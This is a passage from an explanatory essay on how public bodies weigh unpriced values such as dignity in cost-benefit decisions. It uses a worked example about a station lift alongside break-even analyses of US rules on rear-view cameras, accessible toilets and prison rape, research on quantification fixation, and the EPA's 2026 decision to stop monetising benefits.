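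Appeals to equal standing can also count against distributional weights. LPE Project's *Equity in Regulatory Cost-Benefit Analysis* warns that Americans have strong norms of formal equality and might object if officials openly gave some people's benefits more weight than others'. It adds that there is no direct evidence of this, and that the public might approve or pay no attention. A defender of weights can answer that weights are meant to count people equally, and that counting dollars equally gives more influence to people who have more of them. Both sides appeal to equality, so the council has to decide whether to count people equally or pounds equally.

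### What to write down

Officials can record these considerations without scoring them. The Equality Act 2010 already requires British public bodies to have "due regard" to advancing equality for the groups it protects. In the United States, OMB's withdrawn guidance advised analysts describing a rule's effects on dignity or fairness to consider asking the people likely to experience those effects.

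An invented record for the lift might look like this, if the money came from the evening bus.

| Who is affected | What happens to them | What claim they have | Whether the council heard them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 wheelchair users | They can reach the train unaided | Equal access to a service that the town provides for everyone else | Yes, at two meetings |
| 25 evening bus passengers | They lose their usual way home from work | The council promised to run the bus until next spring | No, because both meetings took place during their shifts |
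| 40 disabled swimmers | They still have no accessible changing room | The same kind of claim as the wheelchair users, and an older request | No, because nobody invited them |

None of these entries would appear in a benefit-cost ratio. A councillor who reads them learns that the council is about to break a promise, and that the swimmers have been waiting longer for much the same thing. Entries about claims can be wrong, so they should include evidence. An entry about a promise should give its date and the document that records it, and a claim of need should rest on what would happen to the person without help.

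The last column is the easiest to fill in dishonestly. A council can hold a meeting after it has made up its mind and then write "yes". To guard against this, officials could record what each group asked for, what the council changed as a result and, if it changed nothing, why. They should also note how they chose between people with equal claims, because the result alone doesn't show whether Davies won the flat in a draw or the officer simply handed it over.

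Recording claims next to weighted figures risks counting the same thing twice. If the analyst has already multiplied the bus passengers' losses by 2.07 because they are poor, a councillor shouldn't count their poverty against the decision again. The promise is a separate claim, because the council would owe it to the passengers even if they were rich. The missed hearing is also separate, and the council can still remedy it by holding a third meeting when the passengers are not at work.

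## How can a decision be made when a value has no number?

A council that knows who gains, who loses and what it has promised them still has to choose. A sensible first step is to try the procedure that needs the least judgement, because it may settle the matter before anyone has to say how much dignity is worth.

Suppose the council has four options for the station, which 30 wheelchair users rely on. Each option's shortfall is its ten-year cost minus the value of the time it saves.

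| Option | Shortfall | Wheelchair users' access | Nests lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | £43,000 | All 30 travel unaided | 6 |
| Footbridge with lifts | £103,000 | All 30 travel unaided | 6 |
| Long ramp | £23,000 | 20 travel unaided, and staff carry the 10 who cannot manage the slope | 3 |
| Staff on call | £3,000 | Staff carry all 30, but nobody has to book a day ahead | 0 |

### Dropping dominated options

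One option dominates another when it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The lift dominates the footbridge because both give the same access and destroy the same number of nests, but the footbridge's shortfall is £60,000 larger. The council can drop a dominated option without deciding how much any criterion matters. It only has to rank the options on each criterion, so the test works for dignity as well as for money.

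The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets American vehicle standards, faced a similar choice when it looked for ways to stop drivers reversing over people they cannot see. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Visibility* (2014) predicts that a rear-view camera would prevent 28% to 33% of these crashes and a warning sensor only 8%. In a vehicle that already had a screen, the camera was also cheaper, at $43 to $45 compared with $79 to $138 for the sensor. In a vehicle without a screen, the camera cost $132 to $142, so the sensor could be cheaper, and somebody had to decide whether the camera's extra safety was worth the money.

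Ruling out dominated options rarely leaves only one. At the station, the lift, the ramp and the staff on call each beat the other two on at least one criterion. The test can also give the wrong result if the list of criteria is incomplete. If residents still want the footbridge, the council should ask why. They may have noticed that it would stay open when one of its lifts broke down, an advantage that is not in the table.

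HM Treasury tells British officials to drop any option that fails to meet the proposal's objectives, except for carrying on as usual, which they keep as a benchmark. This requires more judgement than checking for dominance, because somebody has to write the objectives. The council would reject staff on call if its objective were that wheelchair users travel unaided, but not if its objective were that nobody has to book help a day ahead.

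### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis calculates how much a policy's unmeasured benefits would have to be worth to cover the gap between its monetised costs and monetised benefits. Dividing the gap by the number of people or uses gives a figure that is easier to judge. The lift's £43,000 shortfall works out at £168 a year for each of the 30 users, or £1.68 a journey if each makes 100 journeys a year.

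British officials apply the same idea to any important assumption by calculating its switching value, the level at which the option would start or stop being value for money. For example, the lift would cover its cost without any allowance for dignity if it saved passengers about 8,500 hours a year instead of 8,000. The council might find it easier to check how many hours the lift would save than to agree on a value for dignity.

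An analyst can also solve for the probability at which a rule would break even. Sunstein lists a US Coast Guard rule on identity cards that would cost $26.5 million a year. The Coast Guard put the damage from an average terrorist attack at about $3.47 billion, so the rule would break even if it prevented one such attack every 131 years.

### The rear-view camera rule

In 2007 Congress ordered the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require a wider view behind new vehicles. Drivers of cars and other light vehicles were killing about 210 people a year by reversing over them, and about a third of those killed in such crashes were children under five. NHTSA expected 73% of new vehicles to have rear cameras by 2018 even without a rule, so it estimated the effect of fitting them to the other 27%. This would cost $546 million to $620 million a year and would eventually prevent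 13 to 15 deaths and 1,125 to 1,332 injuries a year. NHTSA valued the benefits it counted, including less property damage, at $265 million to $396 million.

The uncounted benefits therefore had to fill a gap of $150 million to $355 million, though those extremes combine figures for different cameras and discount rates. When NHTSA used the same camera and discount rate within each comparison, the gap was $161 million to $315 million.

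The wider range works out at $10 million to $27 million for each death averted. The like-for-like figures give roughly $11 million to $22 million, if the more effective camera is the one that prevents 15 deaths. This is in addition to the $9 million or so that the government already counted for each life. But not all of it has to come from the deaths, because the rule also prevents injuries and helps drivers. NHTSA named four benefits that it had not priced:

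- fewer parents would kill or injure their own children;
- people may value a young child's life at more than the standard figure;
- the rule would protect small children, disabled people and the elderly, who are poorly placed to protect themselves;
- drivers would find it easier to park.

NHTSA didn't say how much these benefits would have to be worth. Sunstein tries to fill in the figures, starting with easier driving, which he values at $30 or more per vehicle. NHTSA's figures imply about 4.3 million vehicles a year, so this adds $130 million. (In his 2014 draft, Sunstein gives $180 million, but he multiplies by only 60,000 cars, which would come to $1.8 million.) Some research suggests that parents value a young child's life at $18 million, which would add $45 million. Sunstein also tries $27 million, which would add $90 million instead.

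Together these come to between $175 million and $220 million. That roughly covers the gap at a 3% discount rate ($161 million to $224 million), but not at 7% ($252 million to $315 million). Sunstein considers NHTSA's decision to go ahead "entirely reasonable", and the figures at the lower rate support that view. But most of the total comes from the $30 a vehicle, which is a guess. In many cars a camera would have cost about $45, and Sunstein admits that many buyers did not seem willing to pay that. He suggests that people may not appreciate an unfamiliar device until they have used it.

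The calculation could not have stopped the rule, because NHTSA believed the law required it to act even if the costs exceeded the benefits.

### Accessible bathrooms and prison rape

The Justice Department used break-even analysis explicitly for its 2010 rules on access for disabled people. Wheelchair users can move onto a toilet most safely from the side, but this takes space, and without that space many need another person's help. In single-user toilet rooms whose doors open outwards, providing the space would cost $32.6 million a year more than the monetised benefits. The department expected disabled people to use these rooms 677 million times a year, so the requirement would break even if the benefits that had not been monetised were worth just under five cents a visit.

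Altering rooms whose doors open inwards would cost more and help fewer people. The gap for these rooms was $19.14 million a year for 8.7 million visits, or about $2.20 a visit.

Sunstein, who quotes these figures, warns that dividing a cost into very small units can make it look trivial. For someone who uses a toilet at work 600 times a year (twice a day for 300 days), five cents a visit comes to $30 a year, and $2.20 a visit to $1,320. Analysts should therefore report the total cost and the yearly cost per person alongside the cost per use.

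The US Department of Justice's *Prison Rape Elimination Act Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2012) estimates that full compliance with standards to prevent sexual abuse in prisons, jails and youth facilities would cost $468.5 million a year. For the gravest kind of abuse, the department valued sparing one adult victim at $310,000 or $480,000, depending on the method, and sparing one juvenile at $675,000. On its preferred method, the standards would break even if they reduced the number of victims by 1,671 a year, about 0.8% of the more than 209,400 victims in 2008.

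The US Department of Justice did not estimate how many people the standards would protect. It said only that it was reasonable to expect at least this many. The overall figure also combines very different requirements for each type of facility. Prisons would have to reduce the number of victims by 0.32%, jails by 0.64% and juvenile facilities by 2.55%.

| Rule | Yearly gap to fill | Break-even figure | What officials did not know |
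|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-view cameras | $161 million to $315 million | About $11 million to $22 million per death averted | What the uncounted benefits are worth |
| Toilets, outward-opening doors | $32.6 million | Just under 5 cents a visit | What dignity, safety and independence are worth |
| Toilets, inward-opening doors | $19.14 million | About $2.20 a visit | The same |
| Prison rape | $468.5 million | 1,671 fewer victims | How many victims the standards would spare |

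### Making the judgement less arbitrary

Once analysts have a break-even figure, somebody has to judge whether the real benefit exceeds it. Sunstein suggests three ways to discipline that judgement.

Officials can look for upper and lower bounds on the value. A policy passes if even a low estimate of its unmeasured benefit fills the gap, and fails if even a high estimate doesn't. Suppose every councillor agrees that the passengers' independence is worth at least £50,000 and that the six nests are worth no more than £5,000. The lift then passes, even if one councillor values independence at £60,000 and another at £1 million.

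Officials can also compare the benefit with something that already has an official value. For example, the EPA has valued a non-fatal heart attack at $100,000 to $200,000 and an emergency visit for asthma at $430. In *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits*, the legal scholar Amy Sinden (2019) gives the example of a rule that would save 100 people from partial paralysis. Partial paralysis is presumably less bad than death, so if a life is valued at $9 million, the benefit should be worth no more than $900 million. Such comparisons work well for injuries and illnesses but less well for dignity, because it is not obvious where a daily humiliation belongs on a scale from asthma to death.

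If neither approach works, officials can offer what Sunstein calls a conditional justification. They state what would have to be true for the benefits to justify the costs, so that others can challenge those assumptions and test them as evidence arrives. Sunstein concedes that without bounds or comparisons, break-even analysis may be little more than "a conclusion or a hunch".

### Does break-even analysis answer the question?

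Sinden thinks this concession describes many real cases. She calls break-even analysis an intuitive comparison of apples with oranges, and argues that Sunstein's remedies mostly work by putting numbers back in. In the EPA analyses she studied, the agency used the method in three of the fifteen cases that called for it, and had much to guide its judgement in only one of them.

That case was a rule on air pollution from oil and gas production. Without counting the other pollutants, the rule would break even at $2,900 of benefits for each ton of volatile organic compounds it removed. An earlier study had estimated benefits of $280 to $7,000 a ton, but for other places. The EPA concluded only that there was "a reasonable chance" that the benefits would exceed the costs. The other two rules limited the number of fish and other animals that power plants kill when they take in cooling water. The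 EPA had no data on some of the animals at risk, including endangered sea turtles, and without such data the method only restates the question in terms of money.

Sinden's objection applies to the three American rules to different degrees. It is weakest for toilets with outward-opening doors. Nobody knows exactly what using a toilet without another person's help is worth, but it is hard to believe that it is worth less than five cents. The objection is stronger at $2.20 a visit, because it is less obvious that the benefit is worth that much and the department had no evidence of what users would pay.

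The calculation narrowed the dispute over the camera rule but did not end it. Someone who rejects the rule can now say whether they object to the $30 a vehicle, the value placed on a child's life or the discount rate. But there is still no figure for what it is worth to spare a parent from killing their own child.

The prison figure changes the question most, from whether preventing rape is worth $468.5 million to whether there will be at least 1,671 fewer victims a year. Researchers can investigate the second question after the standards take effect. If sparing a victim is worth more than the department assumed, a smaller reduction would be enough. But the department gave little reason to expect the reduction, so it had replaced a moral question with a factual one that it didn't answer.

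Bounds can create false confidence. Sinden cites Farber's worry that officials will leave out unlikely disasters when they set an upper bound. Suppose a rule costs £50 million and has a 99% chance of preventing £10 million of damage and a 1% chance of preventing £10 billion. On average it prevents about £110 million, so it is worth its cost. But an official might set the upper bound at £20 million because the damage will almost certainly be smaller than that, and would then reject the rule.

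Even a rough comparison can go wrong if officials know too little about what they are protecting. Sunstein imagines spending $200 million on slightly cleaner water in 20 small ponds and lakes, and doubts that the improvement would be worth $10 million per pond or lake. Sinden replies that dragonflies might breed there and control mosquitoes in a crowded area nearby. The break-even figure is still $10 million, but it now seems much more reasonable.

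Break-even analysis also cannot show which of several policies is best. If the passengers' independence is worth £120,000 and the nests are worth little, both the lift and the footbridge pass the test, although the lift is clearly better. To choose between the lift and the ramp, the council has to decide whether letting ten more people travel unaided is worth the extra £20,000 and the loss of three more nests.

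Despite these limits, the method makes it harder to treat dignity as a reason that overrides all others. *Virtue Analysis* argues that officials who must discuss the size of an unmeasured benefit can be held responsible for exaggerating it. This works only if they use the method consistently. Sinden reports the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling's complaint that the White House's regulatory office often used it to make the test easier to pass for rules on terrorism and transport safety, but rarely did so for environmental rules.

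### Cost-effectiveness analysis

If a government has already decided to pursue an aim, it can ask which option achieves it most cheaply. If all the options have the same benefits, British officials need only compare costs. Otherwise they can divide each option's cost by the amount of benefit it provides. HM Treasury calls the result a net present unit cost.

For the camera rule, NHTSA calculated the cost per "equivalent life" saved, a unit that counts injuries as fractions of a death. Cameras cost $15.9 million to $26.3 million per equivalent life, and sensors cost $44.6 million to $94.1 million. Sensors did badly because drivers in tests tended to ignore the warning, or to pause briefly and then keep reversing. The comparison is a good reason to choose cameras over sensors, but not to require either, since even $15.9 million is well above the $9 million the government normally used to value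 a life.

An average cost can also hide the choice that matters. Suppose each of the 30 wheelchair users makes 100 journeys a year. Spread over ten years, the ramp's shortfall is about £2,700 a year for 2,000 unaided journeys, or £1.35 each. The lift's is about £5,040 a year for 3,000 unaided journeys, or £1.68 each. The ramp has the lower average cost, but it leaves ten people dependent on staff. The lift would provide another 1,000 unaided journeys a year at about £2.34 each, and the council has to decide whether they are worth that.

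The result also depends on the unit. A journey up a long, exposed ramp counts the same as one in a lift, and the nests don't count at all. If the council measured success by the number of people who no longer have to book ahead, staff on call would easily be the most cost-effective option. Cost-effectiveness analysis is therefore most useful when people agree on the aim and one unit captures most of what they care about.

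### Multi-criteria analysis

When several unmeasured values matter, the council can score each option on each criterion and combine the scores using explicit weights. Suppose it has dropped the footbridge. For each criterion, the analyst gives the worst remaining option 0 and the best 100.

The ramp is easy to score on money and nests because it falls exactly halfway between the lift and staff on call. For independence, the lift scores 100 and staff on call scores 0. Two-thirds of users could manage the ramp, which suggests a score of 67, but the councillors settle on 60 because they think being carried by staff would be worse when few others are.

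The council then sets the weights. Asking "How important is money compared with dignity?" does not work, because the answer depends on how much money and how much dignity are at stake. The usual solution is to use swing weights, which measure the importance of moving from the worst option to the best on each criterion. The analyst asks the councillors to imagine a scheme that has a £43,000 shortfall, leaves staff carrying everyone and destroys six nests. They then divide 100 points among three possible improvements:

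- letting all 30 users travel unaided (50 points);
- cutting the shortfall by £40,000 (30 points);
- saving all six nests (20 points).

An option's total is the weighted average of its scores. For the ramp, it is (0.5 × 60) + (0.3 × 50) + (0.2 × 50) = 55.

| Option | Independence (50%) | Money (30%) | Nests (20%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Long ramp | 60 | 50 | 50 | **55** |
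| Staff on call | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

The ramp scores highest, but a small shift in the weights would change the result. If independence gets more than about 56% of the weight, the lift wins. If it gets less than about 45%, staff on call wins. Few people could say with confidence that the right weight is 50% and not 40% or 60%, so the council should report that the scoring produced no clear winner.

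The ramp's score for independence is just as important. With these weights, the ramp wins only if it scores more than 50. The councillors can check this by asking whether going from staff on call to the ramp improves independence more than going from the ramp to the lift. If they can't answer, they know the order of the options but not the size of the gaps between them, and the total means little.

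Changing a scale can also change which option wins. If the analyst had left the footbridge in, the worst shortfall would be £103,000, and on the new money scale the lift would score 60, the ramp 80 and staff on call 100. With the old weights, the lift would then win.

| Weights (independence, money, nests) | Money scale | Lift | Long ramp | Staff on call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 30, 20 | £3,000 to £43,000 | 50 | **55** | 50 |
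| 60, 25, 15 | £3,000 to £43,000 | **60** | 56 | 40 |
| 40, 35, 25 | £3,000 to £43,000 | 40 | 54 | **60** |
| 50, 30, 20 | £3,000 to £103,000 | **68** | 64 | 50 |

Nobody would have changed their mind about dignity, money or swifts. But keeping money at 30 points would be a mistake, because those points used to represent £40,000 and would now represent £100,000, so each pound would count for less than half as much. The analyst should raise the points for money to 75. With points of 50, 75 and 20, the ramp again scores highest. Dropping dominated options before setting the scales would have avoided the problem.

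These weights also imply prices. If 30 points are worth £40,000, then 50 points are worth about £67,000, so the councillors have put a price on the passengers' independence. A council that objects to pricing dignity can leave money out of the scoring and compare each option's score with its cost at the end, but it still has to decide whether a better score is worth the extra money.

Adding up scores can also hide a very bad result on one criterion behind good results on the others. An analyst who lists "independence" and "dignity" as separate criteria may count the same benefit twice. The method's main advantage is that it shows where people disagree. If two councillors choose different options, they can see whether they scored the ramp differently or gave the nests different weights.

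### Tables, reasons and discussion

A council can also compare the options without reducing each to a single number, using an appraisal summary table like those British officials prepare for ministers. The table for the station might look like this, again with invented figures.

| | Lift | Long ramp | Staff on call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monetised costs and benefits | £43,000 shortfall | £23,000 shortfall | £3,000 shortfall |
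| Unmonetised effects | 30 people travel unaided, six nests lost | 20 people travel unaided, three nests lost | Nobody travels unaided, no nests lost |
| Risks | It breaks down, and staff have to carry people again | Ice closes it in winter | Nobody is on duty when a train arrives |
| Cost to the council | £725,000 | £300,000 | £40,000 |
| Who gains and loses | All wheelchair users gain, as do people with prams | Those who cannot manage the slope gain nothing | Wheelchair users gain a little, and other passengers gain less |

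The table keeps facts visible that a total would hide, such as the ten people who gain nothing from the ramp. But it provides no weights, so councillors have to choose their own, and nobody can check them. The order in which councillors consider the information may also influence their judgment. HM Treasury tells officials to rank the options on the monetised figures first, and then to consider everything else. Someone who has seen that the staff-on-call option has the smallest shortfall may treat the other rows as reasons to make an exception to that ranking. The council could reduce this risk by having some councillors read the descriptions before they see the figures.

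Written reasons make the weighing easier to check when they state the comparison that decided the matter and a fact that would have changed the result. A passenger can't check "We considered all relevant factors," but the council could instead write, "We chose the lift over the ramp because letting ten more people travel unaided is worth the extra £20,000 and the loss of three nests. We would have chosen the ramp if those ten could have managed the slope." If a surveyor later finds a gentler route for the ramp, the council will know that it should reconsider.

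Discussion is most useful when people have first recorded their own views. The councillors could score the options separately, compare their scores, discuss the largest differences and then score again. Suppose one gives the ramp 80 for independence and another gives it 30. They may be imagining different slopes, in which case they can visit a station with a similar ramp. If they agree about the slope but not the score, they can ask wheelchair users which improvement matters more to them. As the deliberative polls showed, a discussion can change people's views without proving that the new ones are right, so the council should publish the scores from before and after the discussion.

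### When the options still have no ranking

After all this, the councillors may still find that neither the lift nor the ramp is better. The two may be on a par, "better" may be vague, or there may be no ranking between them. In any of these cases, more precise figures are unlikely to help.

Officials can look for a new option. An architect might be able to move the lift shaft and save the nests at little cost, which would remove the main objection to the lift. Officials can also prefer an option that is easy to reverse. The council could put staff on call for a year and build the lift later, but it could not easily bring the swifts back after destroying their nests. Sunstein notes that reversibility matters when officials expect to learn more. The drawback of waiting is that staff will carry the passengers for another year.

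Sunstein also borrows a distinction from the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser. To "choose" is to select an option for a reason, while to "pick" is to select one without a reason for preferring it, as a shopper does with identical tins. Picking saves time in daily life, but a government agency has to justify its decisions more fully, and on the usual view of American law a decision made by picking would be arbitrary and therefore unlawful. But the council would have reasons for most of what it did. It could explain why it rejected the footbridge, why it kept the lift and the ramp, and why it found neither of those two better than the other. It could then decide between them by a vote or even a coin toss, as long as it admitted doing so.

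Some decisions are harder because they would change the values people use to judge them. Ullmann-Margalit called making such a decision "opting". A town that floods its valley for a reservoir may in time become a place where few people care about farming. Its later satisfaction would then be weak evidence that it chose well. The same would be true if it kept the valley and became more attached to it. Sunstein thinks governments face such choices when their basic values are at stake and they have no helpful figures, but he hopes these choices are very rare.

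Sunstein argues that when the benefits of acting could be very large, it is arbitrary to require a government to prove that they justify the costs before it acts. He points out that people sensibly buy insurance without knowing how likely a disaster is. If the council does nothing at the station, staff will go on carrying passengers up the steps, and the council should have to defend that as well.

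If the council finds no ranking of the options but still builds the lift, it should record that it found none, so that no analyst later treats £43,000 as the town's price for dignity.

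## What happens to unmeasured values in actual decisions?

British and American guidance tells decision makers to consider unquantified effects. Whether they do is hard to check, because ministers and agency heads rarely record how much weight they gave each effect. Researchers have therefore examined what agencies' published analyses leave out and run experiments to test whether people neglect unquantified effects. In 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped assigning monetary values to some health effects, and HM Treasury told British officials to rely less on such values.

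### What American agencies leave out

Sinden studied the EPA because commentators often describe it as the federal agency most experienced in cost-benefit analysis. Sinden started with 52 major rules that the White House finished reviewing between October 2002 and September 2015. (A major rule is usually one that affects the economy by at least $100 million a year.) Sinden dropped seven, including four that loosened regulations and so counted lost health benefits as costs. For the other 45, Sinden recorded how the EPA described the benefits it had not priced.

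All 45 analyses left out several kinds of benefit, and three priced none. In 36 of them (80%), the EPA called some of the missing benefits "important", "significant" or "substantial", though in nine of these 36 it hedged with words such as "potentially".

This method requires no new measurements, but it depends on officials' choice of adjectives, and an agency defending a rule has a reason to call its unmeasured benefits important. Some analyses that used no such adjectives also left out a great deal. One, on lead paint, priced young children's loss of future earnings from lower IQ and some adults' medical costs for heart disease, but none of lead's other health effects.

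In 15 of the 45 analyses, the priced benefits were, or may have been, smaller than the costs. In eight of those 15, the EPA had described the unpriced benefits as important or used a similar term, so subtracting costs from priced benefits could not show whether the rule was worthwhile.

*Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty* (Masur and Posner, 2016) examines all 106 major rules that federal agencies issued from 2010 to 2013.

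| What the agency put a figure on | Number of rules |
|---|---|
| All costs and benefits | 2 |
| Some costs and some benefits | 48 |
| Costs but no benefits | 36 |
| Benefits but no costs | 9 |
| Neither | 11 |

Forty-seven rules gave no figure for any benefit, and twenty gave none for any cost. A company can usually say what a filter or a training course will cost, but the benefit often depends on who would otherwise have fallen ill.

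According to the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, the White House more recently reported that 36.7% of 30 major rules from the 2023 fiscal year "did not quantify either costs or benefits". The count excludes rules that mainly transfer money. The quoted phrase could mean that these rules lacked a figure for at least one of the two, or for both. In Masur and Posner's earlier sample, 53% of rules lacked at least one figure and 10% lacked both. That suggests some improvement under the first reading, but under the second, matters have become much worse.

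### Is the problem missing data?

Agencies usually attribute gaps in their measurement of a rule's effects to practical problems. Of the 104 rules in Masur and Posner's sample that had some gap, agencies blamed missing data, modelling difficulties or similar problems in 77, and said in only nine that an effect could not be quantified even in principle. Sinden found no EPA analysis that described a benefit as intangible or incommensurable with money. The most common specific explanation, given in more than two-thirds of the analyses, was a lack of time, money or other resources.

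Some of the missing facts would have been easy to collect. When the Department of Health and Human Services set rules for "gluten-free" labels, it did not know how much of the food eaten by people with coeliac disease carried the label. Masur and Posner point out that it could have asked them. The Department of Homeland Security let some immigrants stay with their American relatives while it considered their applications, but said it could not estimate how long families had previously spent apart. Masur and Posner suspect that the department did keep statistics on its waiting times. Even those statistics would not have measured the distress of separation.

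In six of the nine cases where agencies said an effect was unquantifiable in principle, they cited values such as equity, dignity and fairness. Masur and Posner found that all six rules also had ordinary economic benefits that the agencies could have priced. One rule widened the group of employees who could ask for adjustments at work because of a disability. The agency expected the rule to protect their dignity, but also to make some of them more productive and less likely to quit. A member of the public sent in research that valued such adjustments at $1,000 to $5,500 per worker, but the agency still gave no figure.

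The audits probably understate how often values are hard or impossible to measure, because an official who sees no way to price dignity may never list it, leaving no gap for a researcher to find. Gaps attributed to "missing data" can also remain after the data are collected. Only seven of the 45 EPA analyses put a figure on any ecological benefit, and a better count of fish would not by itself show what a healthy river is worth. Still, when a number is missing from an American analysis, the most likely reason is that nobody did the research.

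As a result, the priced benefits often have little to do with a rule's purpose. Scientists have studied fine particles (pollution specks less than 2.5 micrometres across) far more than most other pollutants. Of the 33 clean-air analyses in Sinden's sample, 15 priced only the benefits of reducing fine particles, although all of those rules would also reduce other pollutants. Fifteen rules in the sample targeted hazardous chemicals such as benzene and arsenic, but the EPA put no price on reducing those chemicals for 13 of them.

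This became a problem for the EPA in court. Its 2011 rule on mercury from power plants would cost $9.6 billion a year. The EPA priced only one harm from mercury, the lower IQ of children whose mothers ate certain freshwater fish while pregnant, and valued preventing it at about $5 million. It described other harms at length, including damage to the heart, memory and wildlife, but gave no figures for them. It estimated the rule's total benefits at $37 billion to $90 billion, almost all from reducing fine particles.

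The Supreme Court ruled against the EPA in 2015 because the agency had not considered costs when it decided to regulate. But Masur and Posner think that the ratio of costs to mercury benefits, 1,920 to 1, also influenced the justices. Justice Scalia wrote that it was not rational to impose billions in costs for "a few dollars in health or environmental benefits". An earlier study that Sinden cites estimated that cutting power plants' mercury would have heart benefits worth $3.3 billion to $4.9 billion a year, which is less than the rule's cost but hundreds of times the figure the justices saw.

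### Do people favour whatever has a number?

The audits show what analyses omit, but not how readers respond. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 experiments with more than 23,000 participants. In most, people chose between two options, each better on a different attribute. The researchers randomly chose which attribute to show as a number and showed the other in words, symbols or a bar chart.

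In one experiment, 1,000 people chose between a three-star hotel at $100 a night and a five-star hotel at $400. Half saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols. The other half saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars. Among people who saw the ratings as numbers, 51.6% chose the five-star hotel, compared with 33.0% of those who saw the prices as numbers.

| Option | Chosen when its stronger attribute was the number | Chosen when its weaker attribute was the number |
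|---|---|---|
| Dearer hotel with a better rating | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| Intern with a better management grade but a worse calculus grade | 83.8% | 68.9% |
| Conference site that is better connected but less sustainable | 78.0% | 60.8% |
| Employee likelier to advance but less likely to stay | 44.2% | 21.8% |
| Park with a greater benefit but lower efficiency | 84.1% | 75.0% |

The researchers call this pattern "quantification fixation". The employee experiment shows it most clearly because some participants saw both attributes in the same format. When both were numbers, 27.9% chose the employee who was more likely to advance, and when both were in words, 32.7% did, a difference that could easily be chance. Mixing the formats changed people's choices. The share choosing that employee rose to 44.2% when only the chance of advancement was a number, and fell to 21.8% when only the chance of staying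 was. Governments usually mix formats too when they present policies, giving costs in money and describing dignity in words.

The park experiment is the closest to public policy. Two thousand people imagined helping their city choose between two proposed parks. One scored 75 out of 100 for community benefit and 25 for efficiency, and the other had the reverse scores. The effect disappeared when the researchers wrote the same scores as awkward fractions, 51/68 and 23/92. The park with the greater benefit then got 72.7% of the choices when benefit was shown as a number and 78.4% when efficiency was.

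Chang and colleagues conclude that people rely on numbers partly because they are easy to compare. People can see at a glance that 75 is three times 25, but comparing two descriptions takes more work. Participants who said they were comfortable with numbers relied on them more, while their skill with numbers made no clear difference. The researchers also tested whether people take a number as a sign that an attribute is important, and found no evidence that they do.

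The bias can cost people money. In another experiment, participants hired a real worker and earned a bonus based on that worker's quiz score. Workers' scores in a maths game predicted their quiz scores better than their scores in a game about angles did. When only the angles score was shown as a number, participants gave the maths score less weight and earned about 6% less.

Most participants were members of the public answering two- or three-minute surveys. They did not have to argue with colleagues or publish their reasons, as an official might. The team repeated the result many times with different choices, but had less success outside surveys. When it advertised a vote between two charities on Facebook and Instagram, only 236 people took part, and the difference, 48.3% against 35.6%, fell just short of statistical significance.

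It is also uncertain how far the results apply to values such as dignity. The words and symbols in these experiments carried much the same information as the numbers, so a participant could work out that four cash symbols meant $400. Nobody can convert "staff carry wheelchair users to the platform" into a score like that. This difference might make the bias worse. But a vivid description can move people more than a statistic, and Chang and colleagues suggest that people may give numbers less weight in moral choices. The experiments are good evidence that format affects decisions, but they can't show how much officials underweight dignity.

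The council could test itself for this bias by giving half the councillors the usual summary, with the £43,000 shortfall as a figure, and the other half a version that calls the shortfall "a small part of the lift's cost". If the second group is much keener on the lift, the council should discuss why before it votes.

### The EPA stops pricing cleaner air

In its analysis for a rule on gas turbines, the EPA announced on 12 January 2026 that it would no longer monetise the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, according to Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). The EPA said it would consider other techniques in the meantime and keep counting the emissions that each rule prevents, according to *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Arnold &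 Porter.

The change affects a large share of the benefits that American regulators have monetised. The Cato Institute's *Should PM2.5 Regulation Be Decentralized?* reports that EPA rules accounted for at least 71% of the monetised benefits of major federal rules from 2006 to 2016. Most of the EPA benefits came from preventing deaths from fine particles. If the EPA had followed the new policy in the years Sinden studied, at least 15 of the 33 clean-air analyses would have had no monetised benefits.

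The EPA's main reason was that its old methods gave the public "a false sense of precision". According to Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, the agency objected to giving single figures for uncertain effects, questioned whether making air cleaner than the national standard requires has much benefit, and noted that reducing particles often accounted for most of the benefits of rules aimed at something else. Sinden's audit shows that the last point is accurate, but preventing an early death is just as beneficial when the rule that prevents it was aimed at mercury.

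The EPA denied that it would ignore people's health. "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering", a spokesperson told ABC News (2026), and the agency's head, Lee Zeldin, said it would still consider lives saved when setting limits. Declining to price an effect is indeed different from ignoring it, and philosophers who object to pricing dignity rely on the same distinction. But an agency that stops pricing an effect needs some other way to show how large it is.

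E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule* reports that the EPA's final turbine rule gave no estimate of health benefits, although the 2024 proposal had estimated them at up to $670 million. Instead the EPA listed some of the health effects, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations*. It also counted emissions, but Robinson objects in *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution* that we can learn almost nothing about health from tons of pollution unless someone also estimates who breathes it and what it does to them. Officials who doubted only the dollar value of a life could have published the number of deaths avoided, or a range if they doubted that number too.

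Critics use the 2024 national standard for fine particles to show how much such estimates can matter. Robinson reports that, for the year 2032, the EPA put the cost at about $590 million and the benefits at more than $22 billion, with at least 2,000 deaths avoided. The EPA's own announcement had given higher figures of up to 4,500 deaths avoided and $46 billion in benefits. The estimates are imprecise, since they differ by a factor of about two, but even the lower benefit figure is about 37 times the cost. The standard would still be worthwhile if the EPA had overstated the benefits thirtyfold. Its costs would exceed its benefits only if fine particles did hardly any harm at these levels. Resources for the Future notes that expert panels have repeatedly concluded that the particles cause early deaths, and that most experts the EPA consulted saw no evidence of a safe level.

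Resources for the Future also points out that the EPA had published ranges and sensitivity tests alongside its central estimates for decades, and that costs are uncertain too. The turbine analysis includes six lines on that uncertainty, with an acknowledgment that its cost estimates might be too high, but it still gives the costs in dollars. This difference in treatment is hard to defend as caution.

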